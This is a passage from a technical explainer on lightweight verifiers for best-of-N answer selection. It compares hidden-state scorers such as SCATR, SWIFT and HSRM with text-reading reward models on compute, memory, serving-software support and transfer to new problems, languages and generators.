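The pairwise loss can use a problem only if it has both a correct and an incorrect chain. If the generator solves the problem with probability p, the chance that N chains include both is

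$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

If the generator solves a problem 90% of the time, the chance of sampling both correct and incorrect chains is 57% with 8 chains and 99.9% with 64. Sampling more chains therefore makes more easy and very hard problems usable for training the scorer.

Even so, a fixed budget of chains is more useful when it covers more problems. At the same success rate, spreading 6,400 chains over 800 problems would give about 456 usable problems, while spreading them over 100 would give only 100. Chains for the same problem also have a lot in common, so the scorer would learn less from the 64th than from the first chain for a new problem. But if labelled problems are scarce, sampling 64 chains for each makes good use of them.

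Choosing problems of suitable difficulty avoids some of this waste. Montgomery and colleagues used ten models of varied strength and dropped the problems that all ten solved or all ten failed.

Yu and colleagues kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect chains, but they seem to have sampled only one chain per question. If so, the correct chains come from questions the generator solved and the incorrect ones from questions it failed, so a scorer can separate them partly by recognising hard questions. Keeping equal numbers *for each problem* would remove this shortcut, because the question alone would not help predict the label. The pairwise loss also removes it.

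Finally, the labels need checking. Li and Zhu first marked about 255,000 chains with software that extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. They then had a language model review the chains that the software hadn't accepted as correct. The review changed 3.1% of the labels, and in 98% of those cases the software had marked a correct answer as wrong, often because of an unusual format. A scorer trained on the original labels could have learned to penalise unusual formats.

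## What does scoring cost in deployment?

A small scorer that reads hidden states takes almost no computation if the software running the generator can output those states during generation. Otherwise, the generator has to process each finished chain a second time. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, that second pass takes more computation than scoring the chain with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

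### Counting operations

Take an 8-billion-parameter generator that writes 32 chains for one problem, each with 10,000 tokens in 200 steps. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Writing all 320,000 tokens therefore takes

$$2\times(8\times10^{9})\times320{,}000\approx5.1\times10^{15}$$

operations. The same rule gives the cost of each kind of scorer:

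| Scorer | Input for 32 chains | Operations | Share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model reading the text | 320,000 tokens | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 88% |
| 0.6-billion-parameter model reading the text | 320,000 tokens | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5% |
| 0.6-billion-parameter model reading step vectors, like TrajSelector | 6,400 vectors | 7.7 × 10¹² | 0.15% |
| SWIFT, with 270,000 parameters | States of 320,000 tokens | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 0.003% |
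| 2-million-parameter encoder, like HSRM | 6,400 vectors | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0005% |
| SCATR, with 5 million parameters | 32 vectors | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 0.000006% |

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. For chains of this length, including it would increase the generator's estimated compute by about a sixth.

Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs about five orders of magnitude fewer operations than a 7-billion-parameter PRM. This is consistent with the example, in which the encoder has 3,500 times fewer parameters and processes one vector where the PRM processes 50 tokens, for a combined factor of 175,000.

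Running the 7-billion-parameter verifier takes as much computation as generating 28 more chains, so a verifier of that size has to beat a vote among 60 chains rather than 32. The 0.6-billion-parameter text model takes as much computation as two or three chains. All the hidden-state scorers in the table take less than a tenth of the computation of one chain, so the differences between them don't matter in practice, even though SCATR needs 24,000 times fewer operations than the TrajSelector-sized model.

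### Why reading is faster than writing

The number of operations is a poor guide to running time. A generator writes one token at a time because each token depends on the one before, and for every token the GPU must read all of the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights, which take about 5 milliseconds to read on an H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The arithmetic for a single token takes far less time, so most of the GPU's computing capacity goes unused.

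*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) reports 7.0 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B on a lightly loaded server. At that speed, generating a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 70 seconds. A verifier has the whole text from the start, so it can process thousands of tokens together each time it loads its weights. An H100 can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on such work, so a 7-billion-parameter verifier would process the same chain in about a third of a second.

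Generating the 32 chains in parallel narrows the gap, because they share each fetch of the weights. But each chain also has its own key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for its earlier tokens. The GPU has to fetch this cache for every new token, and it reaches 1.3 GB by the end of a 10,000-token chain. By a rough estimate, generating all 32 chains takes a little over two minutes and verifying them takes 11 seconds. The large verifier therefore takes less than 10% as much time as the generator, although it does 88% as much arithmetic. On a busy server that generates more chains at once, generation uses the GPU more efficiently, so the verifier's share of the time rises.

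### A thousandfold speedup in proportion

Shyamal and colleagues measured how long SCATR and the 1.5-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-PRM took to score each chain. On coding problems, SCATR took 0.15 to 0.20 milliseconds and ReasonFlux-PRM took 25 to 137 milliseconds. On mathematics, SCATR took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds and ReasonFlux-PRM took 119 to 189 milliseconds. SCATR was about 110 to 1,100 times faster.

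For 32 chains, the PRM would take between 1 and 6 seconds at these speeds, and SCATR less than a hundredth of a second. Since the generator needs about two minutes to write the chains, replacing the PRM with SCATR would shorten the whole job by 5% at most. (Chain lengths and hardware in the experiments may differ from those in the example, but by the estimate above, a 1.5-billion-parameter model would read 10,000 tokens in about 75 milliseconds, which is within the measured range.)

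SCATR's time of 0.2 milliseconds per chain can cover only the small network, since a generator with billions of parameters could not reprocess a chain that quickly. Shyamal and colleagues assume that the hidden state is available from generation with no extra computation.

Guo and colleagues also measured only the scoring. SWIFT's running time and operation count were both orders of magnitude lower than those of six reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The chains were at most 1,024 tokens long, but scoring isn't a much larger share of the total for shorter chains, because they take less time both to generate and to score.

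Scoring takes up a larger share of the total time when the generator is fast. Some image generators produce a picture in a single pass, while the usual verifier is a language model that has to process the finished picture. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a verifier that reads the image generator's hidden states. This cut the time per candidate from 277 to 102 milliseconds, which the paper reports as a 63.3% reduction, but the 102 milliseconds appear to leave out finishing the chosen picture. With six candidates, the total time fell by 54%, from 1,662 to 767 milliseconds. A faster scorer could save a much smaller share of the time for a language model that writes for a minute or more.

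### How much memory the states take

Hidden states take up a lot of memory if the server keeps them all. For each token, Llama-3.1-8B produces 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, these take up 270 KB, about twice as much as the token's key-value cache.

| States kept | Used by | One chain | 32 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | SWIFT | 2.7 GB | 87 GB |
| Four layers, every token | Reduced SWIFT | 328 MB | 10.5 GB |
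| Last layer, end of each of 200 steps | TrajSelector | 1.6 MB | 52 MB |
| Five layers, last 16 tokens | LiLaVe | 0.7 MB | 21 MB |
| One layer, last token | SCATR | 8 KB | 0.3 MB |

The 87 GB in the top row exceeds an H100's 80 GB of memory. HSRM keeps at most 100 step vectors, so it needs half as much memory as TrajSelector.

SWIFT doesn't actually need to store any of this, because its score is a ratio of two sums. A server can keep both sums up to date as the generator writes, adding each token's gated reward to A and its gate to B:

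$$A_t=A_{t-1}+g_t r_t,\qquad B_t=B_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad R_t=\frac{A_t}{B_t}$$

For the four-token chain from the earlier example, the sums develop like this:

| Token | Reward | Gate | A | B | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The final score is 2.8, as before. The server also doesn't need to hold all 33 vectors for the current token at once, because the gate and the reward both start as weighted sums over the layers. The software can add each layer's contribution as soon as the layer finishes and then discard the vector. The server then stores four numbers per chain instead of 2.7 GB, though someone has to build this calculation into the serving software.

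The shortcut also works only once SWIFT's weights are fixed, because every weight update during training would require the original states again. If every chain ran to the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the states for SWIFT's 48,000 training chains would fill about 13 TB for Llama-3.1-8B. The states for HSRM's 32,000 GSM8K training chains, which come from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, would fill at most 13 GB.

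Researchers who study hidden states run into limits on storage and speed. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, a 2026 paper, reports about 3 TB of stored data, most of it hidden states. Saving the states during generation slowed the models substantially, and the whole project took several weeks to months of computing.

### Getting the states out of the server

Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for experiments with open models, can return hidden states directly. Companies usually serve models with faster software, which discards intermediate results as soon as possible. vLLM, one of the most popular open-source programs of this kind, had no built-in way to save hidden states until version 0.18.0. It now writes them to a file and returns the file's location, because they are too large to send back with the answer, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting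 hidden states from vLLM*. Four layers for 8,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB.

At first, this feature saved states only for the prompt, not for the generated tokens. To score a finished chain, a user had to send the problem and the chain back as a new prompt and ask for one more token. This works because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a single pass over the text recovers the states at every position. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used the same approach, generating chains in vLLM and then running each through the model again.

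In the worked example, the extra pass takes another 5.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, slightly more than re-reading the chains with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, and adds perhaps 13 seconds to the two minutes. A hidden-state scorer used this way may still choose better than the PRM, but it no longer takes less compute.

Newer documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, lists an option to save states for generated tokens too, which removes the need for the extra pass. It is off by default, and vLLM's documentation for version 0.22.0 doesn't mention it, so many installed copies probably lack it. Using the feature has other costs:

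- The server has to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that they don't hold up other requests.
- The feature occupies the setting for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the generator checks them together. Schmitt-Ulms puts the speedup from speculative decoding at up to 2 to 5 times. If a server can't use both, as seems likely, the loss would far outweigh anything a cheap scorer saves.
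- vLLM saves last-layer states from before the generator's final normalisation, which rescales them. Transformers returns them after normalisation for Llama and similar models. A scorer trained on one version would receive unfamiliar numbers from the other.

Even when two programs define hidden states the same way, they don't produce exactly the same values. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis that generated answers in vLLM and replayed them in Transformers, found small but significant differences in token probabilities between the two. It is safest to train a scorer on states from the software that will supply them in deployment.

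Other tools capture hidden states while the generator is writing. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in from IBM that can feed these states to lightweight probes. Yu, Xiong and colleagues compared the plug-in with their own library, DMI-Lib, using each to copy every layer's hidden states to the computer's main memory. Even at one request per second, the plug-in made each token take 5 to 8 times as long, because generation had to wait for every copy. At that rate, a chain that normally takes 70 seconds would take about 6 to 9 minutes.

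DMI-Lib copies hidden states in the background, and the time per token for Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. That adds 3 seconds over 10,000 tokens. If 32 chains generated together are also delayed by 3 seconds, capturing their states takes about as long as having the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM read them. A scorer that needs the state from only one layer at the end of each step would require far less copying, so its delay should be smaller.

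Support for returning hidden states varies across other serving software. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes a TensorRT-LLM option that returns them along with the answer. Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates* setting can return no hidden states, only the final token's, or every token's. A scorer like SCATR needs only the final token's. LMCache's *Hidden states* feature keeps them in a separate pool of main memory so that they don't compete with the key-value cache, but it is off by default.

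None of this shows that anyone uses hidden states to choose between answers in a live service. vLLM's documentation lists training draft models, distillation and offline analysis as uses for its hidden-state feature, and the papers on SWIFT, SCATR and HSRM report only benchmark tests. Yu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the slow adoption to the software rather than to a lack of demand. Another reason may be that hidden states save little time over a modest text verifier.

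### Closed models and GPU memory

Customers of a closed model can't use any of these tools. Even the logit version of SWIFT needs a logit for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, while commercial APIs that return probabilities usually do so for only the few most likely tokens. Customers can still use majority voting, a score built from those few probabilities, or a text scorer. The provider has full access to the model and could run a hidden-state scorer itself.

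A text scorer needs its own GPU memory. Li and Zhu list about 15 GB for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter PRM, 107 MB for EORM and 4 to 7 MB for HSRM. On an 80 GB GPU, the 8-billion-parameter generator leaves 64 GB, enough for the caches of about 48 chains of 10,000 tokens. Loading the PRM on the same GPU reduces that to about 37 chains. The server then generates fewer chains at once even while the PRM is idle, which may add more time than the scoring itself. A 0.6-billion-parameter scorer needs 1.2 GB, slightly less than the cache of one chain.

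### When the generator changes

A hidden-state scorer is fitted to one version of one generator. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights and therefore its hidden states. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, also changes the hidden states. Replacing the generator can change the length of the hidden-state vectors, for example from 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B to 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, in which case the old scorer can't run.

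Fitting a new scorer as small as SCATR's takes minutes, while fine-tuning the generator as a verifier with LoRA took Shyamal and colleagues between 6 minutes and almost three and a half hours. Most of the work is producing new training chains. The problems and their answers can stay the same, but the new generator has to write new solutions, and software has to grade them and save their hidden states.

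By the estimate above, generating 5,000 training chains, as many as LiLaVe used, takes between five and six hours on one GPU if each chain has 10,000 tokens. That is as much generation as answering 156 questions with 32 candidates each, and as much GPU time as running a 7-billion-parameter verifier on about 1,800 questions. It adds little time per question for a service that answers many thousands of questions between updates, but someone with a few hundred questions would save time by running the large verifier.

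A text scorer can still run after any change to the generator, but EORM's results on unfamiliar chains suggest that it may choose less well. A hidden-state scorer may also keep working after a small change such as light quantisation. Checking either scorer takes a few hundred labelled chains from the updated generator, so it makes sense to keep a set of problems with known answers and run each new version of the generator on them.

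## Do scorers hold up on unfamiliar problems and models?

A trained scorer often works about as well on new problems of a familiar kind as on held-out problems from its own dataset. When the field, programming language or generator changes, it often does no better than a score that needs no training. Some of that loss is harmless for best-of-N because it only makes the scorer worse at recognising hard problems, but the rest makes it worse at choosing between answers to the same problem.

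Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between a scorer's training data and the data it meets in use. It comes in several forms:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The problems, but not their kind | From one set of Python exercises to another |
| Difficulty | From grade-school problems to olympiad problems |
| Field or programming language | From mathematics to code, or from Python to Java |
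| Length of the chains | From ten steps to several hundred |
| Generator | From Llama's chains to Qwen's |

In practice several of these usually change together. Olympiad problems, for example, are harder than grade-school ones and also produce longer chains.

### New problems and harder problems

The SCATR results in earlier sections all came from training on one dataset and testing on another. To measure how much the change of dataset lowers accuracy, Shyamal and colleagues also trained the scorer on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The table shows best-of-16 accuracy averaged over four generators.

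| Test set | Trained on half of the same set | Trained on another set |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.8 | 69.5 (KodCode) |
| KodCode | 69.0 | 68.8 (HumanEval) |
| MATH-500 | 77.3 | 76.9 (AIME) |

Changing the dataset caused no visible drop in performance. The amount of training data also differed (82 problems from HumanEval against 1,000 from KodCode), so the comparison isn't clean, but a large drop would have shown up.

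The difficulty of the problems may matter more. When SCATR was trained on AIME and tested on the easier MATH-500, it beat the best confidence rule by 6.3 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 0.2 and 0.4 points with two other generators. When it was trained on MATH-500 and tested on AIME, it lost to the confidence rule with two of the three generators. AIME has so few problems that this is only weak evidence.

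Li and Zhu trained HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 and tested it on OlympiadBench without further training. HSRM beat EORM in all eight combinations of training set and generator, and came close to a 7-billion-parameter PRM. They conclude that HSRM had learned reusable features of good reasoning. But the comparison doesn't include any untrained rule, and even when they trained HSRM on OlympiadBench itself, it beat the best such rule by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. A scorer that had learned little more than a preference for short or probable chains might have transferred about as well.

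### Probes moved between GSM8K and MATH

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems and then judged their own answers. The untrained score was the probability a model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The probe, a small neural network, read 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens) at the end of the same prompt. The table gives AUROCs.

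| Model | Test set | Probability of "yes" | Probe trained on the same set | Probe trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

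The probe beat the probability of "yes" in five of six cases on familiar problems but lost in five of six on unfamiliar ones. Moving from GSM8K to the harder MATH lowered performance by 0.17 on average, three times as much as moving the other way.

The models ran with 16-bit weights on GSM8K but 8-bit weights on MATH, where they could also write twice as many tokens. Gulati and Wunder point out that they can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the new problems. An operator who quantises a generator and also gives it new problems would face the same combination of effects.

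These AUROCs also use only one answer per problem, so they don't show whether the probes got worse at choosing between answers to the same problem. The probes may mainly have got worse at recognising hard problems. That would help to reconcile this result with HSRM's, because HSRM's pairwise loss doesn't reward recognising hard problems.

### From mathematics to code

Shyamal and colleagues tested a bigger jump with the scorers they made by fine-tuning each generator. They don't report the same test for SCATR itself. This table averages accuracy on HumanEval and KodCode:

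| Generator | Scorer trained on code | Scorer trained on mathematics | Best confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 35.2 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.9 | 54.5 | 58.7 |

They describe the transfer as often competitive. With GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell by just over a point, but that was enough to erase the scorer's lead over a rule that needs no training. With Qwen3-1.7B, the scorer trained on mathematics did clearly worse than the rule. It was still worth using only with OLMo-2-7B. Moving from code to mathematics reduced accuracy less. Accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500, but on AIME it fell by 1.5 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 6 with Qwen3-1.7B.

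### A new programming language

Campos, Klassert and Ulges ran a much more detailed test on code in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two open generators, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers labelled the programs by running the benchmark's tests. Each generator then reread its own programs and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each was correct.

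The untrained score, called confidence, is again the probability of "yes". It differs from the token confidence used by DeepConf and requires an extra pass over every program. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the judging prompt, trained on 512 correct and 512 incorrect programs.

To test scorers on a different programming language, they used 454 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic programming challenges, in Python, C++ and Java. They used 60% of the problems for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The split was the same for all three languages, so a scorer trained on Python was never tested on the Java version of one of its training problems. Because each language had fewer than 90 test problems, they evaluated on the validation and test problems together and repeated the experiment on three different splits.

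The table shows pooled AUROCs for predicting whether a program is correct. LAT (Linear Artificial Tomography) looks for a direction that separates passing from failing programs for the same problem.

| Score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
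| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |

The probe initially did much better than confidence for both generators. Switching to a new language erased that lead for gpt-oss. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe kept a lead of 0.035, which was no longer statistically significant, though LAT's lead of 0.044 was significant. Confidence's performance barely changed, as expected for a score with almost nothing fitted to a particular language.

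Every method was weak at choosing between programs. In a new language, the within-problem AUROC (which counts only pairs of programs for the same problem) was between 0.58 and 0.64 for all methods and both generators. Plain confidence was the best method for Qwen3-Coder, at 0.629.

Campos and colleagues also examined what the probes had been relying on by training the same kind of probe on hidden states from the original generation. They took these states either at the last token of the problem, before any code existed, or at the last token of the code.

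| Generator | State read | Same language, pooled | Same language, within problem | New language, pooled | New language, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Before the code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-Coder | End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| gpt-oss | Before the code | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
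| gpt-oss | End of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| gpt-oss | Judging prompt | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |

(The judging-prompt figures differ a little from those above, apparently because the set of programs was not quite the same.)

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well in the pooled comparison as one also given the program. All ten candidates for a problem share the hidden state that the problem-only probe uses, so it cannot rank them, and its within-problem AUROC is close to 0.5. The new language made Qwen3-Coder's probes worse at identifying hard problems. Their ability to rank candidates for the same problem changed little because it was already poor.

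The gpt-oss probe, by contrast, had a within-problem AUROC of 0.781 at the end of the code in a familiar language, one of the highest for any scorer discussed so far. In a new language it fell to 0.623, losing more than half of its advantage over chance. Pooled AUROC alone would have made both generators appear to have the same problem.

Campos and colleagues also trained scorers on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that call software libraries, and vice versa. They report that predictions of program correctness transfer between the two, since these scorers did roughly as well as scorers trained on the test benchmark. But in four tests (two directions for each generator), no trained method beat confidence by more than 0.006. With Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, where confidence scored 0.815.

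### The causally localised subspace

A probe can rely on anything in the hidden state that went with correctness in its training data, including features that have no influence on the model's own judgment. Campos and colleagues tested a method meant to exclude such features, which other researchers had developed for questions in ordinary language. It looks for the small part of the hidden state that determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no":

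1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly, a base and a source. They can answer different problems.
2. Run the model on both judging prompts and stop at one layer, at the last token before the verdict.
3. Replace part of the base's hidden state with the corresponding part of the source's, and let the model finish its run on the base.
4. Adjust which part gets replaced until the base comes out with the source's verdict.

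The part is a subspace of six directions. If the columns of the matrix R are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, then the base's new hidden state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the subspace is the first. If the base is (3, 1) and the source is (−2, 5), the new state is (−2, 1). If this change also switches the model's answer from "yes" to "no", the first number controls the answer.

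Campos and colleagues derived two scores from the subspace. The value probe is a logistic regression on the six numbers that describe a program's position in it. Counterfactual simulation copies those six numbers into 16 fixed base programs and measures how consistently their verdicts then match the original program's. This requires 16 more runs of the model.

The method's original purpose was to predict whether the model's *verdict* is right, which is a different question from whether the program is right. A model that rejects a faulty program has given a correct verdict. These are the pooled AUROCs for verdicts, where confidence now means the probability of whichever answer the model gave:

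| Score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the subspace helped. In a new language, the value probe beat the best other method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.021. The choice of directions mattered more than their small number, since random six-dimensional subspaces scored only 0.48 to 0.61. Reading the subspace worked as well as the 16 extra runs.

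For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. At some layers, swapping the subspace changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a value probe on that subspace did no better than one on random directions. A subspace can evidently control the model's answer without carrying much information about whether that answer is right.

The scorers did even worse when the benchmark changed. For Qwen3-Coder, the trained verdict scores transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench all fell to between 0.453 and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.552.

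Best-of-N requires picking out the correct program, and the subspace didn't help with that. With Qwen3-Coder, the value probe scored 0.810 in a new language, about the same as the best non-causal methods. With gpt-oss it scored 0.666, which was lower than confidence scored. Even for verdicts, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder had within-problem AUROCs of about 0.62, so the subspace mostly helped to identify problems on which the model judges badly. Learning the subspace takes several GPU-hours per layer, which is hard to justify for choosing between candidates.

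### Text-reading reward models beyond mathematics

Text scorers can work on harder mathematics than they were trained on. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) presents a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM trained only on MATH. This PRM beat Skywork's PRM of the same size at finding the first wrong step in olympiad-level solutions, even though Skywork's started from a model specialised in mathematics. However, the Qwen team's comparison showed that finding an error is a different task from choosing an answer.

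Transfer to mathematics from other domains looks weaker. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports training a PRM on artificial symbolic reasoning and testing it on finding errors in mathematics. The PRM's average F1 rose from 4.1 without this training to 19.2 with 20,000 examples, which is still very low.

*GPRM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter PRM for mathematics that scored 0.71 on MATH answers, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro exam questions, 0.65 on code and 0.58 on GPQA science questions. The low GPQA score is probably due to the difficulty of judging GPQA answers, since a general reward model with 70 billion parameters also fell from 0.79 on MATH to 0.59 on GPQA. A fall in accuracy on a new test is evidence of poor transfer only if a scorer trained for that test does better.

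*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Lee and colleagues trained an outcome reward model and a PRM from the same base models, along with a version of each that writes a critique before its verdict. On mathematics, where people had written the step labels, the ordinary PRM chose answers better than the ordinary outcome model. It had no such advantage across the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro, where a language model had supplied the step labels. A verifier design that works best on mathematics therefore may not work best in law or medicine.

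The outcome model that writes critiques was the most reliable across fields, but it took 0.057 seconds per chain, over 100 times as long as the ordinary models. That is too slow for a lightweight verifier, unless the faster ones don't work.

### Longer chains

A PRM that scores a chain by its lowest step score is more likely to reject a correct chain the longer the chain is. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it accepts a correct 10-step chain with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, but a correct 100-step chain with a probability of only 13%. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about the errors on individual steps, a PRM's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays bounded.

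Long chains also leave more room for a model to make a mistake and then correct it. In the human-labelled mathematics solutions that Lee and colleagues used, 15.3% contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer. The PRMs did especially badly on these, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM did worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. PRM training usually treats everything after the first mistake as wrong, and the larger model may have learned that rule better.

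The effect of chain length on choosing answers is less clear. Across the 14 MMLU-Pro fields, the correlation between average chain length and a verifier's gain over majority voting was −0.06 for the ordinary PRM, −0.61 for the PRM that writes critiques, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two outcome models. With so few fields, a correlation must reach about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant, so only the result for the critique-writing PRM is significant.

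That PRM was also at a disadvantage because it trained mostly on short chains and was tested on longer ones. Lee and colleagues had discarded training critiques that disagreed with the step labels, which removed many long chains because disagreement was more common on them. Researchers can cause this kind of distribution shift by accident, and they can easily notice it by comparing chain lengths before and after filtering.

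Most of these chains had fewer than 15 steps, while a reasoning model can write hundreds of paragraphs. Montgomery and colleagues and Li and Zhu worked with chains that long, but they trained each scorer on the same kind of chain they tested it on. They found that scorers work better when they read only the final answer, but their experiments don't show how a scorer trained on short chains performs on long ones. Reading only the answer should help there too, since answers vary much less in length.

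### Another generator

HSRM also worked with Llama generators when Li and Zhu trained a new HSRM for each one. They present this as generalisation across model families. The result is evidence that the method suits more than one family, but it doesn't test whether a scorer trained on one generator works on another. Scorers that read hidden states rarely can, because the layout of hidden states differs between generators.

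A text scorer can at least run on any generator's chains. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on chains from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on chains from that model and four others. The critique-writing outcome model performed best overall, but they didn't train scorers on the other generators' chains for comparison, so we don't know how much performance the scorers lost by switching generators. The clearest measurement still comes from EORM, which lost about half or more of its gain on unfamiliar generators.

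### Why a scorer breaks

A scorer can rank chains well in training by using a cue that only correlates with correctness, such as length. If wrong chains in the training set tend to be long, the scorer learns to score short ones higher. In the coat problem, the shortest chains may well be the ones that wrongly treat the two price changes as cancelling out.

All the candidates for a problem share its topic and difficulty, so a scorer that misjudges these still makes the same choice in best-of-N. This is why Qwen3-Coder's probes could lose 0.10 in pooled AUROC without getting worse at choosing among candidates.

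Removing cues such as length before training made transfer from GSM8K to MATH much worse when Gulati and Wunder tried it. They fitted a linear formula that predicted the probe's inputs from seven surface features, including the number of words, digits and arithmetic symbols, then trained the probe on what was left over. The losses were 0.25 to 0.41 instead of 0.11 to 0.27. With Llama, the AUROC fell to 0.448, below chance.

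Their explanation is that the formula itself doesn't transfer. Let X be the surface features of the new data, $B_{\text{old}}$ the formula fitted on the old data and $B_{\text{new}}$ the one that would fit the new data. Subtracting the old prediction from the new inputs F leaves

$$F - XB_{\text{old}} = \left(F - XB_{\text{new}}\right) + X\left(B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}\right)$$

The first term is what should have remained after the correction, and the second is a new error that depends on the same features the correction was supposed to remove.

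The surface features were also the most stable part of the experiment. A scorer that used only these features lost at most 0.03 when it was trained on one set and tested on the other. When trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, it beat the probe for two of the three models, and by a wide margin for Llama (0.771 against 0.595). In this test, then, the probes did not fail because they relied on length. Other features in the hidden states must have changed their relation to correctness, perhaps partly because of the 8-bit weights.

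### Mixed training data, refitting and fallbacks

Training on several fields is the simplest precaution. *VersaPRM* (2025) presents a PRM trained on synthetic step-labelled data from many fields to overcome the limits of PRMs made for mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that their ordinary outcome model and PRM chose much better after training on all 14 fields than after training on the test field alone. The extra chains came from other fields, so some of what the models learned from them must have carried over to the test field.

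Training a scorer on a mixture of fields also lowers its performance only slightly. Shyamal and colleagues trained SCATR on equal parts mathematics and code problems, then tested it on code. It averaged 70.9% over six tests, against 71.1% for scorers trained on code alone. They also trained a separate scorer for each field and let the generator choose between them. After they adjusted the prompt, the generator sorted about 3,000 questions without a mistake, so an operator with two specialised scorers can safely keep both. Neither experiment shows that a scorer trained on a mixture will work on a field outside it.

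Recalibration helps best-of-N only if it changes the order of the candidates, which requires refitting the scorer on labelled chains from the new setting. Rescaling the scores to match the success rate on new problems can repair a fixed cut-off, but it leaves the order unchanged. Gulati and Wunder, and Campos and colleagues, do not establish how few labelled chains would be enough for refitting. SCATR's results with small training sets suggest that a few hundred problems would do.

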